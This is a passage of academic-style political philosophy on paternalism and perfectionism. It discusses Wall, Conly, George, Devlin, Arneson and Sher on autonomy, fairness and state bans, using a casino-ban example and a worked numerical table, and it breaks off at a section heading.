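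The size of the differential depends on how much the relationship matters in the person's life. It can be very large when a spouse or an employer interferes, and it is quite small when a stranger interferes once. Wall thinks state interference is closer to the stranger's, because most people's dealings with the state in large modern societies are impersonal. He doubts that these societies have the civic friendship, or the trust between citizens and their government, that some philosophers describe. He calls the differential of wrongful state restrictions "vanishingly small" and thinks people can sensibly plan around such laws as they plan around a river or a mountain.

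This puts Raz's defenders in a difficult position. If a ban is justified, people lose no autonomy beyond the option itself, because only unjustified interference has the further effect that Wall describes. If the ban is unjustified, people can properly resent it, but as long as the state is the one interfering, they still lose little autonomy beyond the option.

Wall's estimate is plausible for a law that most people experience as a fine in the mail. It is less plausible for a man on parole, whose officer can visit him at home and send him back to prison, or for a family that depends on a caseworker's approval. These people have ongoing relationships with the state, so Wall's own criterion implies that unjustified interference by its officials could greatly reduce their autonomy. He also says that the rule of law reduces the significance of wrongful restrictions, because people can plan around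 a restriction if they can predict how officials will apply it. A law that the police enforce only in some neighborhoods, or only when they feel like it, is much harder to plan around than a natural obstacle such as a mountain.

Wall doesn't discuss another difference between laws and mountains. A government that closes one option because it disapproves of it may disapprove of others too, so people who enjoy those have a reason to worry that a landslide wouldn't give them. They lose nothing as long as their own options stay open, but they may hesitate to build a life around something that the next legislature could ban.

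### A casino ban

Wall doesn't discuss casinos, but applying all his distinctions to one law makes them easier to judge. Suppose a state closes its casinos and blocks casino apps, which are legal in seven American states according to National Affairs' *The Case for Prohibiting Vice*. The ban covers poker rooms as well as slot machines.

A professional poker player loses the most autonomy when poker is banned. Reason's *The Addict's Veto* describes Annie Duke, who had been a professional for 13 years when she testified about internet gambling before a committee of the US House of Representatives. Poker is a vital option for her. She has spent years developing a skill that is worth little in any other job, and a ban would end the life she has chosen even though she could still become an accountant. It would be hard to show that poker at this level is worthless, because it takes judgment and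 self-control, and winning is an achievement. Her claim to keep playing is stronger if she can't easily move to a state where poker is legal.

If the casinos went bankrupt instead, she would lose the same option, and on Wall's account her autonomy would suffer almost as much as it does under the ban. Someone who finds the ban outrageous but the bankruptcy merely unfortunate must be objecting to something other than the loss of options, perhaps to the way the state has treated her.

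Suppose a man goes to a casino twice a year with friends, loses $80 and has a good time. He hasn't built his life around gambling, and it doesn't tempt him away from his plans. After the ban, he and his friends go bowling instead. He has lost a little variety and the chance to turn the casino down. Because the state is the one interfering, the differential is tiny even if the ban is unjustified. It would be hard to argue that he now leads his life less on his own terms. But there may be half a million people like him, and Wall thinks the number of people who share an interest affects the strength of a claim to it. Their combined loss matters, even if it is mostly a loss of fun.

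The ban might increase a compulsive gambler's autonomy. Reason's article also mentions Gregory Hogan Jr., who went to prison for a robbery he committed to pay for his online gambling. The harm principle already covers robbery, so the more useful case is a man who ruins only himself. He decides every Monday to stop and is back at the machines by Friday. The Conversation's *How pokies pre-commitment puts you back in charge*, an article about Australian slot machines, reports that gamblers often regret what they have done. The machines are enticing for him in Wall's sense, and without them he might keep to his decision to stop. But if he switches to an illegal game, he gains nothing and may end up owing money to worse people.

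The same ban therefore deprives one person of a career and another of a couple of evenings, while a third may regain control of his life. Wall's account has no formula for adding these up, but it does suggest ways to improve the law. If the state exempted poker rooms, the professional would keep her vital option and the compulsive slot player would still be free of the machines, although the ban would not help compulsive poker players.

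A perfectionist most wants to reach someone unlike any of these three, such as a retired man who plays the slots five days a week, can afford it and regrets nothing. The compulsive gambler already wants to stop, so a ban that helps him serves his own goals, and defending it doesn't require a theory of objective goods.

Wall's distinctions support different conclusions about this case. If the retired man has arranged his life around the machines, they may be a vital option for him, so the ban takes away a good deal of his autonomy. If slot machines are as worthless as split pebbles, that autonomy did him little good, so he may not have lost much that matters. But he also gains nothing from better options that don't engage him. The perfectionist can say that his life has improved if he joins a fishing club and comes to love it, but if he stays home and watches television, he has lost the company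 of the other players and gained nothing in return.

### What the estimate leaves out

Wall limits the lecture to what autonomy contributes to well-being, and he sets aside the idea that others must respect a person's decisions even when they aren't good for her. So even if he is right that a casino ban takes very little autonomy from the occasional visitor, he hasn't shown that the visitor has no right to gamble.

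Wall also suggests that people may have an interest in being respected. If they do, a wrongful restriction makes them worse off both by removing options and by disrespecting them. You can resent someone who wrongly takes away an option you never cared about, and Wall says you shouldn't be impressed if that person points out that you have plenty of others. The "vanishingly small" differential in autonomy doesn't measure this disrespect, so a perfectionist who cited it as the whole harm of an unjustified ban would leave out the part that often bothers people most.

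Wall gives a further reason for caution in a 2023 chapter, summarized by the University of Arizona's Freedom Center. He argues that too much deference to others about what matters in life is incompatible with autonomy, and that it can be better to decide such things oneself, even if someone else would have decided them more successfully. He is writing about people who choose to defer, as most of us do with doctors and accountants. But if people can lose something by willingly letting an adviser decide how they should live, they presumably also lose something when a legislature decides for them.

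Vital options also cause trouble for any general law, because they differ from person to person and the law can't take account of millions of histories. Exemptions help when a legislature can identify the people who need them, as it might with professional poker players. It would have a much harder time identifying everyone whose closest friendships depend on a weekly card game. A ban can therefore cause little loss on average and still take something essential from a few people whom the legislature could hardly identify.

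### Conly on worthless liberties

Sarah Conly goes further than Wall in *Paternalism, coercion and the unimportance of (some) liberties* (2017). She considers the view that liberty is valuable in itself and consists in having options, which implies that people lose something valuable whenever they lose an option, even if they gain more in exchange. Conly replies that some options have no value, so losing them isn't bad in any respect. If people are also likely to have better lives without such an option, she thinks removing it is simply good, with no loss to regret.

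Trans fats illustrate the idea well. Suppose a restaurant can fry potatoes in either of two oils that taste the same, but one is much worse for the heart. If the government bans that one, it is difficult to say what the diners have lost. Wall might largely agree, since he thinks that adding worthless options generally doesn't improve a good set. But he would want to know who the diners were before calling the option worthless, because an option that means nothing to most people may be vital to someone. The claim that a ban takes away nothing of value is much more doubtful for casinos.

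Conly's reasons for coercion also differ from a perfectionist's. In the introduction to *Against Autonomy*, she proposes that governments ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow. She relies on evidence from psychology and behavioral economics that people are bad at working out how to get what they want. She would grab the arm of a man about to drink antifreeze that he mistook for a sports drink, and she thinks smokers are making a similar mistake more slowly. About 20 percent of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite taxes and warnings, and she thinks most of them wished they didn't.

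She doesn't draw a sharp line between people who understand a risk and people who don't. Many motorcyclists who refuse to wear helmets "sort of know" how dangerous it is, and she thinks most of us are in that condition most of the time. Whether to interfere then depends on the benefits and drawbacks, including how people feel about being controlled. This allows a great deal of coercion, probably more than many perfectionists would want, but the coercion is meant to help people reach "their own ultimate goals," not to replace those goals with better ones.

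A perfectionist can borrow Conly's claim that some liberties are worthless, but not the rest of her argument. Conly can cite smokers' own regret as evidence that a cigarette ban makes them better off. The retired man at the slot machines has no regrets, and he may be choosing what suits his goals. Anyone who wants to close the casino for his sake has to show that his goals are poor and that he would have a better life without them, even if he never came to agree.

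## Wall and Arneson on the common good and fairness to people who choose badly

If Wall is right, a casino ban would reduce most people's autonomy very little. But a law also needs a reason in its favor. Hardly anyone would lose much autonomy under a law against green socks, but no legislature should pass it. In *Enforcing Morality*, Wall argues that the state has a reason to improve the moral surroundings its citizens share, and that fairness to people who tend to choose badly can also support a ban.

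### From shared surroundings to state action

By a society's ethical environment, Wall means the morally significant features of the society that affect all or almost all its members. These might include how heavily companies advertise gambling, or whether people admire those who get rich from it. He calls the deliberate effort to improve such features ethical environmentalism. Ordinary citizens can take part in it, but Wall also wants to use the state, for this reason:

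1. The ethical environment of a society is an important part of its common good.
2. The state may legitimately advance the common good.
3. So the state may legitimately improve the ethical environment.

In the chapter *Ethical Environmentalism I*, Wall (2023) argues that officials even have a duty to do this. He doesn't think the duty follows simply from the fact that laws shape the environment whatever officials intend. A law that lets corner stores install slot machines will change what a neighborhood is like, but someone could accept that and still want legislators to consider only crime and tax revenue.

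People do have a stake in their surroundings, though. Wall's earlier chapter *Moral environmentalism* (2013) begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had no sympathy for the American conservatives campaigning against pornography in 1991. Nagel still granted that they had a genuine interest at stake, because sexual liberty creates a culture in which it is harder for them to keep up their way of life and pass it on to their children. Wall defends protecting such interests in general, but he does not defend the conservatives' ideals. Parents who hope their children will love music have the same kind of interest at stake if the town's music school has closed and every café has a slot machine.

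The second premise is more controversial than it looks, because Wall's common good includes measures that benefit some people at the expense of others, while most people agree only that the state may do things that benefit everyone. Some of the losers may even have less than they would in a fully just society, provided that the measure makes society more just overall and helps the transition to full justice. A professional poker player whose career ends with the casino ban could be one of them. Governments already impose losses like hers when they reroute a highway or sign a trade agreement, so this isn't a decisive objection, but it means that calling a measure part of the common good doesn't settle who should bear the losses.

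Wall limits the project to the shared public world and leaves out people's private thoughts and activities. It clearly covers a casino on Main Street but not a card game in someone's kitchen. A betting app is harder to classify, because people may use it in private but nearly everyone sees the advertisements.

The argument also doesn't establish which means to use. A town could improve its ethical environment by reopening the music school, without fining anyone. Arneson, who reviewed the book in 2025, adds that Wall has shown at most that such projects are acceptable in principle. People could also try to improve moral life in their own families and workplaces, or send help abroad, and either might do more good for the same effort. To justify a ban, Wall needs his argument about fairness.

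### Vice as pollution, and morality as shared belief

Robert George also appeals to a society's moral environment, but he is mainly worried about vice. In *The Central Tradition*, he denies that threats alone can make people good. A man who avoids brothels only because he fears arrest is no more virtuous for it, because virtue requires doing the right thing for the right reason. On George's reading, Aristotle thought the law could still calm people's passions and give them better habits, after which some would come to appreciate the good for its own sake. George believes the state may use coercion to give people some protection from corrupting influences.

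George's example is a couple who forbid their teenage sons to look at pornographic magazines. If other boys pass the magazines around freely, the parents will find the rule hard to enforce, and their sons will resent it more. The parents have no authority over other people's children, so only public officials can do anything about the other boys. In a passage that Contemporary Thinkers excerpts, George compares pornography to carcinogenic smoke from a factory, which does worse harm than its smell. He thinks pornography's main harm is to people's character, and through it to institutions such as marriage, rather than the shock it causes.

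The comparison is weaker for adults than for children. Everyone near the factory breathes the smoke, but a magazine has little effect on a man who never opens it. George could answer that some vices are very tempting, and that adults who give in change the culture for everyone else. That may be true of some vices, but he would have to show it for each one, as a public health department has to show that a particular chemical causes cancer. If the concern is mostly about teenagers, a legislature could begin by banning sales to them.

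George's theory reaches fewer activities than Wall's. Mulgan, reviewing George's book *Making Men Moral*, observes that George would suppress only what is morally forbidden, not what is merely second-best. A liberal who believes that hardly any self-regarding activity is forbidden could accept George's principle and change almost nothing in the law. To justify closing a casino for the sake of the contented retired man at the slots, George would have to show that playing them is wrong. Wall might need to show only that the man's life is worse than it could be. *Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice*, an essay on George, objects that many people subject to his laws have no good reason to regard the forbidden acts as immoral. Wall faces a similar complaint from gamblers who can't see why gambling has little value.

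Devlin would have avoided that complaint by asking what people in the society actually believe. He thought lawmakers could find out by consulting the ordinary person, such as a juror, and should tolerate as much individual freedom as the society could survive. He thought a ban required real indignation or disgust at a practice, not mere dislike. Because the beliefs that hold societies together vary, he accepted that one society might use the law to protect monogamy and another to protect polygamy.

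Devlin would therefore have no reason to remove slot machines from a town that loved them, however worthless they were. He might also allow a town to ban a harmless activity it detested, a ban that Wall and George would both reject. Wall's slavery objection applies here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the limits of law explains it with Bernard Williams's argument that, although a practice may threaten a society's survival, it doesn't follow that the society has a moral right to survive in its present form.

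Wall also describes a more refined version of Devlin's view. It holds that legislators should enforce their constituents' morality because every citizen in a democracy has an equal claim to help define it, and a legislator's own moral judgment has no special authority. The duty extends only to beliefs consistent with democracy, so it wouldn't protect slavery, but it could have protected Britain's laws against homosexuality in the 1950s. Devlin favored repealing those laws, but he thought the public had a right to keep them if it judged them necessary to preserve its morality.

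### What we owe depends on what is good

Many liberals would reject an earlier step in Wall's argument. They accept that there are truths about how to live, but they want the law to enforce only what people owe one another. Wall calls this "narrow morality," which includes duties not to kill or deceive people and to treat them fairly. Broad morality includes narrow morality as well as ideals of character, duties to oneself, and the value of things such as art and wilderness.

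Wall replies with what he calls the integration thesis. According to the chapter summary of *Ethical Environmentalism II* (2023), the parts of morality are so closely connected that nobody can properly deal with one while ignoring the others. His main argument is that laws that don't seem to distribute anything often have winners and losers, and we can ask whether the result is fair.

Suppose a city spends $5 million on each of two equally large neighborhoods, building a library with a swimming pool in one and a hall full of slot machines in the other. Many people would say that the city has cheated the second neighborhood. They could hardly say so without assuming that swimming and reading do more for people than slot machines. Fairness belongs to narrow morality, but in this case it depends on a judgment about what makes a life go well.

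A liberal could resist the thesis by measuring fairness differently. The liberal philosopher John Rawls compared people's shares of things useful for almost any plan of life, such as income and basic liberties. By that measure, the city could treat both neighborhoods fairly by giving them $5 million each and letting them decide how to spend it. So the thesis is most convincing to someone who already believes that justice concerns how well people's lives go, not just what resources they have. Arneson believes this, which is one reason he finds Wall's argument for paternalism more persuasive than many liberals would.

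Wall also uses the integration thesis against Devlin. Few people doubt that claims about what we owe one another can be objectively correct, as the claim that slavery is unjust seems to be. If part of what we owe others depends on what makes lives worthwhile, then claims about worthwhile lives can also be objectively correct. The state should then enforce true morality rather than whatever its citizens happen to believe.

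### The fairness argument

Arneson first made a version of the fairness argument in 1989. As he presents it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, people differ greatly in how well they choose, largely because of their genes and upbringing. A perfectly prudent person would pick the best option anyway, so paternalistic laws at most save her the time it takes to reject the bad ones. In his review, Arneson imagines that such people would use heroin only when it made their lives better. Others choose less well, and a law that removes a dangerous option may help them a great deal.

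Good choosers also tend to have better lives. So a state that refuses to pass paternalistic laws lets the better-off keep a small advantage and leaves the worse-off exposed to a large danger. Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who would otherwise be badly off. On those theories, the state may have a duty to restrict people's freedom for their own good, even if they would all prefer that it didn't. Arneson concludes that opposition to paternalism looks like "an ideology of the good choosers."

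The strength of this argument depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose a legislature is considering banning slot machines in a town of 100 adults. Eighty are prudent, enjoy the machines in moderation, and would each lose 2 points of well-being under the ban. Of the twenty imprudent adults, fifteen would obey the law and gain 10 points each, because they would keep their savings and spend more time with their families. The other five would find illegal machines, pay more to play them and sometimes get arrested, so they would lose 6 points each.

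The prudent people lose 160 points altogether. The imprudent ones gain 150 and lose 30, for a net gain of 120. If every point counts equally, the ban makes the town worse off by 40 points. But if the legislature gives extra weight to gains and losses among the twenty, the ban produces a net benefit once their points count more than about 1.33 times (160 ÷ 120) as much as everyone else's. Plenty of people who care about inequality would accept a weight of 1.5 or 2.

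The argument gets weaker as more people evade the law. If only ten of the twenty obeyed, the imprudent group would gain just 40 points, and these would have to count more than four times as much. If only seven obeyed, the group would be worse off under the ban, so greater concern for them would give the legislature a stronger reason to reject it.

| Imprudent people who obey | Imprudent people who evade | Net effect on the twenty | Plain sum for the town | Weight needed for the ban to win |
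|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | +120 | −40 | more than 1.33 |
| 10 | 10 | +40 | −120 | more than 4 |
| 7 | 13 | −8 | −168 | no weight is enough |

Evasion causes another difficulty, because the most reckless people are the most likely to break the law and to have very bad lives already. If the state gives priority to the worst off, their losses should count most. In the earlier example of the town where fifteen people obey, suppose that their gains count 1.5 times as much as the prudent people's losses. The ban's weighted gain exceeds the loss if the evaders' losses also count 1.5 times, but if those losses count three times, the weighted gain falls to 135 points, less than the loss of 160. Wall accepts that what is fair depends on how many people a law affects, how much each of them gains or loses, and how well off they would otherwise be. He is right that these calculations can favor a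 restriction, but they can also favor leaving people alone.

A heavy tax can create the same problem without any lawbreaking. Voigt, in *Paternalism and equality*, points out that poor smokers may find it harder than rich ones to quit in response to a tobacco tax. Those who keep smoking then pay more and get no health benefit. If this happens often, a ban could be fairer than the tax, even though it takes away more freedom. But many people would evade a ban on something as addictive as tobacco.

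A legislature should also compare the ban with other policies, not just with doing nothing. It could tax the prudent gamblers lightly and spend the money on treatment for the twenty. If this policy gave the twenty 100 points and took only 40 from the prudent, it would be better than the ban even by a strongly egalitarian standard.

The retired man at the slots is the hardest case for a perfectionist. By his own standards he is prudent and would lose something under the ban, but a perfectionist who thinks he is wasting his life will consider him imprudent and expect him to gain. The fairness argument can't settle which description is right, because it applies only once we know how much each person would gain or lose. It applies most easily to people who choose badly by their own standards, and anyone who rejects perfectionism could use it to justify helping them.

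### Experiments on volunteers

Wall had already applied the argument to medical research. Jansen and Wall (2009), in *Paternalism and fairness in clinical research*, defended rules that stop people from volunteering for certain medical experiments. A healthy adult may understand that a trial is dangerous and can't benefit her, and still want to join. Jansen and Wall argued that regulators could turn her away because looser rules would mostly hurt people who are rash or too trusting of doctors.

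Some volunteers want to help future patients and aren't choosing badly. Jansen and Wall replied that regulators can't write rules that separate these people from poor decision-makers. They added that people have duties to respect themselves, which make some risks wrong to take even for others' sake. Edwards and Wilson (2012), in *Hard Paternalism, Fairness and Clinical Research*, doubted the first reply because regulators might be able to find out what a volunteer values. They also thought that the freedom to join such a trial could matter more than equality.

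If regulators could tell the groups apart, they could avoid most of the loss caused by a general rule. In the town of 100, a ban that applied only to the twenty imprudent people would produce a gain of 120 points, even without extra weighting. But the state would also be telling those twenty adults that it considers them incompetent to spend an evening as their neighbors do.

That would undermine Wall's answer to another objection, that paternalistic laws insult people. Jansen and Wall argued that a rule for everyone need not insult anyone in particular, because it implies only that some unnamed people choose badly. Voigt finds this answer unsatisfying even for general rules. People who never wanted the forbidden option can ignore the law, but someone who did want it learns that the state thinks her choice shows poor judgment. A general ban makes the insult less personal, but it also restricts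 people who didn't need it.

### Whose fault is a bad choice?

Many people will feel that the twenty gamblers have only themselves to blame. If an adult knows the odds and loses his house anyway, it seems unfair to take the machines away from his careful neighbors. Wall agrees that responsibility weakens a person's claim to help, but he doesn't think it always removes that claim. In the town where fifteen people obey, the ban succeeds easily if the imprudent group's points count double, but it narrowly fails if their own fault reduces the weight to 1.2, which gives them a weighted gain of 144 points.

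Wall's more original reply is that someone is also responsible for the framework in which people choose. A gambler decides whether to put his wages into a machine, but in a democracy the citizens decide together whether his corner store will have one. Wall thinks that if they license the machines knowing that some of their neighbors will go bankrupt, they share responsibility for the bankruptcies, even if the gamblers are also at fault.

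Voigt argues that this reply fails. If a gambler is responsible for his losses in the sense that matters to fairness, then it is fair for him to end up poorer than his neighbors. By licensing the machines, the citizens have only given people an opportunity to become unequal in a fair way, so someone who cares about equality has no reason to object.

Her objection works if equality is the only concern. Wall might say that citizens should also care about how badly things go for the gambler, just as a town might put a railing on a clifftop path even though only careless walkers fall. But it isn't obvious that a town owes a railing to competent adults who have read the warning sign and prefer an open view, and an opponent of paternalism would say the sign is enough. So the citizens' responsibility for the framework gives them a reason to ban the machines only if they already have a duty to protect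 informed adults from themselves, which opponents of paternalism deny.

Arneson's reply is better. He accepts that people can be at fault for their choices, but points out that nobody chooses the genes or childhood that made them impulsive. So a man may gamble voluntarily, understanding the odds, and still be the kind of person who gambles that way largely because of bad luck. As Voigt explains, a choice can be voluntary enough for interference with it to count as hard paternalism, even if it would be unfair to make the chooser bear the consequences alone. This defends the fairness argument in many cases, but not very well when a man with excellent judgment gambles away his inheritance out of laziness or spite.

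### Where Arneson parts from Wall

Arneson finds the rest of Wall's case less convincing than the argument about fairness. He agrees that the state may sometimes coerce people for their own good, but he doubts that it has reasons to act other than people's welfare.

Wall thinks natural beauty and great art have a value that doesn't depend on what they do for people, and that this gives us duties to protect them. He argues that looking at the Grand Canyon with awe improves a person's life only because the canyon is valuable in itself, so its value in itself can't be neatly separated from its value for people. Arneson accepts this but denies that it gives us any reason to preserve a canyon for its own sake. Suppose we could make the Grand Canyon more likely to survive for millions of years, but knew that no conscious being would ever see it or benefit from it in any other way. Arneson says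 we would have no reason to do so. He says the same of a painting that nobody will ever look at, and calls this the "lonely planet" objection.

Many people would disagree and feel there is something wrong with blowing up a beautiful, uninhabited planet for fun. Arneson mostly reports his own judgment about such cases and offers little argument for it. The disagreement matters little for most arts subsidies and national parks, since people see the art and visit the parks. It matters more for coercion, because a state that forbids people to use their land needs a reason strong enough to justify their loss. If Arneson is right, the state can't justify that loss by appealing to the beauty of a valley that nobody will ever see.

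Arneson is also doubtful about wrongs that harm no one. Wall thinks it can be wrong for gladiators to fight to the death even if they freely agree to it, because people have no right to consent to treatment that fails to respect them as rational beings. Arneson suspects that what we owe one another depends only on benefits and harms and on how fairly people share them. The gladiators aren't a difficult case for him, because the one who is killed loses the rest of his life. "Dwarf tossing" is a better test of his view. If the man being thrown wears protective gear, enjoys the work and earns a good living, and nobody else suffers, Arneson would have to say that the contest isn't wrong. He could support a ban if the contests led people to treat others of short stature with contempt, but he would need evidence that they did.

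Although Arneson is concerned with welfare, he argued in his paper on Feinberg that everyone who has a reasonable chance of a good life has a moral duty to make something worthwhile of it. The duty is vague, and many very different lives satisfy it. He thinks it would be wrong to coerce people who fall a little short, and that coercing someone for his own sake might be justified only when he fails egregiously. But people can also fulfill the duty by being useful to others, so the retired man who plays the slots five days a week might satisfy it by looking after his grandchildren on the other two.

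## Sher on autonomy as responsiveness to reasons

Wall and Arneson look for gains large enough to outweigh the autonomy that a ban takes away. George Sher, a philosopher at Rice University, argues that governments can often promote good lives without reducing people's autonomy much. In *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), he attacks neutrality, which rules out both an opera subsidy meant to improve people's lives and a fine for skipping the opera. Much of what he defends is therefore milder than a casino ban, and he is cautious about force.

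### Acting on the reasons one has

One common argument for neutrality holds that everyone has an overriding interest in living autonomously, so a government does the most good by refusing to act on any idea of the good life. In the chapter *Autonomy and neutrality (1)*, Sher replies that the usual methods of promoting a good are "far less inimical to autonomy than is generally supposed."

His reply depends on his view that people act autonomously when they respond to the reasons their situation gives them. Michael Schefczyk, who discussed the book in a 2012 symposium, explains in *Neutralism, perfectionism and respect for persons* that these reasons depend partly on the person's own desires, history, abilities and character. For example, a woman who loves the sea has a reason to buy a boat, and her brother, who gets seasick, lacks that reason.

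For Sher, a person can act autonomously without doing what he has most reason to do. Sher imagines a man who longs to marry a woman but knows the marriage will fail unless he gives up his career. His talents are modest and the career isn't promising, so he may well have more reason to marry. If he chooses the career anyway, he can still be acting autonomously, because he is acting on a reason he really has.

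This definition weakens the claim that promoting a good must reduce autonomy. If autonomy meant freedom from outside influence, every government campaign would reduce it. On Sher's definition, an influence reduces autonomy only if it makes people worse at responding to their reasons, and some influences make them better at it. A free class might teach a man to follow a string quartet, and so respond to something he used to miss, even if an official set up the class to improve him.

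Sher thinks this definition also gives the argument for neutrality its best chance of success. A cash bonus for going to concerts takes away no options, so a defender of neutrality who measured autonomy by options would have no objection to it. Defining autonomy as responsiveness to reasons at least lets the defender object that the money distracts people from the music.

Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends a view similar to Sher's, on which autonomy is responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. Such a definition may look dangerous, because a government that felt sure it knew people's genuine reasons could claim to make them more autonomous by giving them orders. Sher's version gives that claim less support, because it requires people to respond to reasons themselves, and it counts the man who chose the unpromising career as already autonomous.

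### What each method does to autonomy

Sher considers four methods of promoting a good: creating worthwhile options, offering incentives, shaping preferences by non-rational means, and making threats.

Creating new options is the easiest method to defend. Christoph Henning, another contributor to the symposium, quotes Sher's remark that a state can create institutions that make a way of life possible or help it flourish. For example, a town that builds a rehearsal hall gives its singers something to respond to without damaging anyone's judgment.

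Incentives are harder to assess. Suppose the town pays residents $20 for each choir practice they attend. In his next chapter, *Autonomy and neutrality (2)*, Sher asks whether such payments stop people from judging their options on the merits or give them more attractive options. Schefczyk sees nothing clearly objectionable in such incentives. He imagines a woman promising to leave a man her house if he marries, and compares this with the man winning a house in a lottery. Either might make him more willing to marry, and nobody would object to the lottery win.

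The comparison would also excuse threats, though. A flood that destroyed the man's office might also make him readier to marry, and a flood can't disrespect anyone. Yet if someone threatened to burn down his office unless he married, Schefczyk would certainly object. A better defense of incentives is that a man who ignores the promise is no worse off than if nobody had made it, whereas a man who ignores the threat may lose his office.

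Non-rational influence changes what people want without giving them reasons to want it. Schefczyk's examples include making a man jealous of a rival so that he'll propose. On Sher's definition, how much such influence reduces autonomy should depend on what it does to the person. If a railroad station plays Mozart every morning and some commuters grow fond of it, their fondness gives them a reason to go to concerts, and they can respond to it as they would to any other reason. Most tastes, such as a liking for olives, also begin without reasoning. Jealousy, however, tends to make a man worse at seeing the reasons he has.

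Threats pose a problem for Sher's definition of autonomy. A woman who hands her purse to an armed mugger because she wants to live is responding very well to a reason. If autonomy is only responsiveness to reasons, it isn't clear that the mugger has reduced hers at all.

*On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) describes one account of what is wrong with the mugger's threat. The mugger tries to make his victim do something she would otherwise see no good reason to do, and he doesn't let her own reasons limit how he may treat her. This account is about the reasons people see for themselves, and the contented gambler sees none for doing what the law demands. So it explains why he might object to a fine even if he would be better off without the machines, and even if, as a perfectionist might answer, he already has good reasons to comply and the mugger's victim does not.

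Sher accepts that threats can be harmful. Christine Sypnowich quotes his warning that a government considering force must ask how likely force is to succeed, and whether the gains are important enough to override a general presumption in favor of liberty. She takes him to mean that governments should avoid outright bans. His wording is slightly more permissive, since the gains might sometimes be important enough, but the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the ban.

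### From fear of a fine to love of music

Someone who takes up an activity because of a threat may later continue it for its own sake. George reads Aristotle as hoping for something like this, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas did too.

Sher accepts at least the modest claim that threats could, over time, improve a person's life and even increase his autonomy by helping him lose bad tastes and habits. Schefczyk agrees. The claim is only that this is possible, and it does not recommend threats as a method.

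Under Sher's definition of autonomy, a person can come to do autonomously what he was first forced to do. Suppose a town requires adults to attend a weekly choir practice and fines them $50 for each absence. In the first year, a man goes only to avoid the fine. By the third year, he can hear how the parts fit together, and he looks forward to practice. If the town then repeals the fine and he keeps going, he is acting on reasons that he couldn't see before.

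The story shows a gain in autonomy only if singing is worthwhile, because otherwise the man has learned to respond to a reason that doesn't exist. He must also go because he sees its value, since going out of habit would only replace one unexamined routine with another. Even if he has come to love singing, the town should ask whether a free trial class would have had the same effect without two years of threats.

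The best way to find out whether he has changed is to repeal the fine, since until then nobody can be sure why he goes. This makes the argument a poor defense of permanent laws. Suppose that after three years, 30 of the town's 100 residents love the choir and 70 sing resentfully. The 30 no longer need the fine, and the 70 have already had three years to learn to enjoy singing. A few of them might still do so, and newcomers might need the fine for a while, but the argument gives the town no reason to threaten the same people forever.

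The argument also supports compulsory activities better than bans. Choir practice brings the man into contact with music. The retired man who plays the slots might take up fishing after a casino ban, but the ban does nothing to introduce him to it. Yet forcing people into an activity is normally more intrusive than keeping them out of one, so the argument is strongest for the kind of coercion that is hardest to justify on other grounds.

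Schefczyk would allow interference of this kind only where people broadly agree about what is bad. He thinks that if nobody believes smoking crack can reflect good taste, crack smokers are unlikely to be acting on decent reasons, so the state may step in. He would not let the state run a frightening advertising campaign against extramarital sex, even if such sex generally made lives worse, because some people have reasonable grounds to disagree.

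That limit may restrain overconfident officials, but agreement about what is bad doesn't show that threats will lead anyone to appreciate something better. Even if the man later came to appreciate the singing, that wouldn't settle whether it did him any good while he hated it. The answer depends partly on whether the endorsement constraint is correct.

### Influence that no government can avoid

In the introduction to his book, Sher describes an objection to neutrality that begins with the claim that a state cannot leave people's tastes and incentives alone, though opponents of perfectionism sometimes write as if it could. A police force has to require and reward discipline, courage and respect for authority, so it favors people who prize those traits over people who prize spontaneity, gentleness and compassion. Taxes, zoning laws and environmental policies also favor some ways of life over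 others.

Sher rejects the quick conclusion that neutrality is impossible, because most supporters of neutrality ask only that the state not act in order to promote an idea of the good. A state can meet this requirement when it hires police to keep people safe, whatever traits the policy encourages.

In his chapter on respect for autonomy, Sher asks what is disrespectful about taking benign advantage of a process that would shape people's preferences anyway. For example, a city has to put something on the walls of its stations, even if it's only gray paint. If commuters will get used to whatever is there, the city might as well choose something good.

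This is reasonable advice about station walls, but an otherwise harmless influence can become harmful when somebody intends it. Any set of bus routes makes some places easier to reach than others. Residents can't fairly complain about that, but they could complain if the council drew the routes to keep people away from a mosque. Sher could answer that he is asking only about benign influence, and the council's aim is hostile.

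Even a benign aim can matter, because someone who wants a result may keep trying until he gets it. Suppose a station manager plays Mozart because he likes it. Commuters who never warm to the music can ignore it, and he does nothing further. A council determined to improve their taste will notice that they haven't warmed to it, and may try louder speakers, then free tickets, and eventually a fine. The commuters therefore have more reason to worry about the council than about the manager, even when both play the same music.

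The council could remove much of this worry by announcing what it is doing and promising to do nothing more. So Sher's question helps defend open and limited efforts to shape taste, though not every intended influence.

The fact that governments can't avoid influencing what people value does almost nothing to defend coercion. A city can easily avoid fining people for gambling, even though it has to choose what to put on its walls. Every government has to threaten burglars with punishment, and those threats will affect what people come to value, but it doesn't follow that the government has to threaten gamblers for their own good.

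### Respect as a limit on government

Some supporters of neutrality think the state must respect autonomy, whatever it could achieve by interfering. In their view, the state must treat each person as a rational agent who can shape his own life, and it fails to do so whenever it promotes an idea of the good. Sher notes that they therefore don't have to weigh autonomy against other values. This is an advantage for them, because he sees no obvious reason why a government shouldn't sacrifice some autonomy for strong families or high culture.

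But they must then explain what counts as disrespect. Sher accepts that coercing someone for their own good is disrespectful, because it prevents them from choosing as they think best. Neutrality also forbids the state to subsidize concerts in order to improve people, and it is much harder to show that such a subsidy disrespects anyone. If respect rules out only coercion, it can't support neutrality, since the state could still promote good lives in other ways.

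This result supports subsidizing the opera house much more than it supports the casino ban. In the symposium, Simon Clarke describes a position on which the state must be neutral only when it coerces people, so it could fund the arts but couldn't force anyone to appreciate them. Someone could hold this position and still agree with Sher about opera subsidies, and Sher's admission that coercion is disrespectful gives it some support.

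Schefczyk thinks each person has a right to decide which of his decent reasons to act on. In Sher's own example, the man who chooses his unpromising career over marriage is making a mistake, but anyone who threatened him into marrying would take that decision away from him. Since Sher agrees that the man is choosing autonomously, he can't defend the threat by saying that the man isn't in charge of his choice. Sher would have to argue that a happy marriage justifies disrespecting the man in this way.

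### Goals that people can hardly avoid

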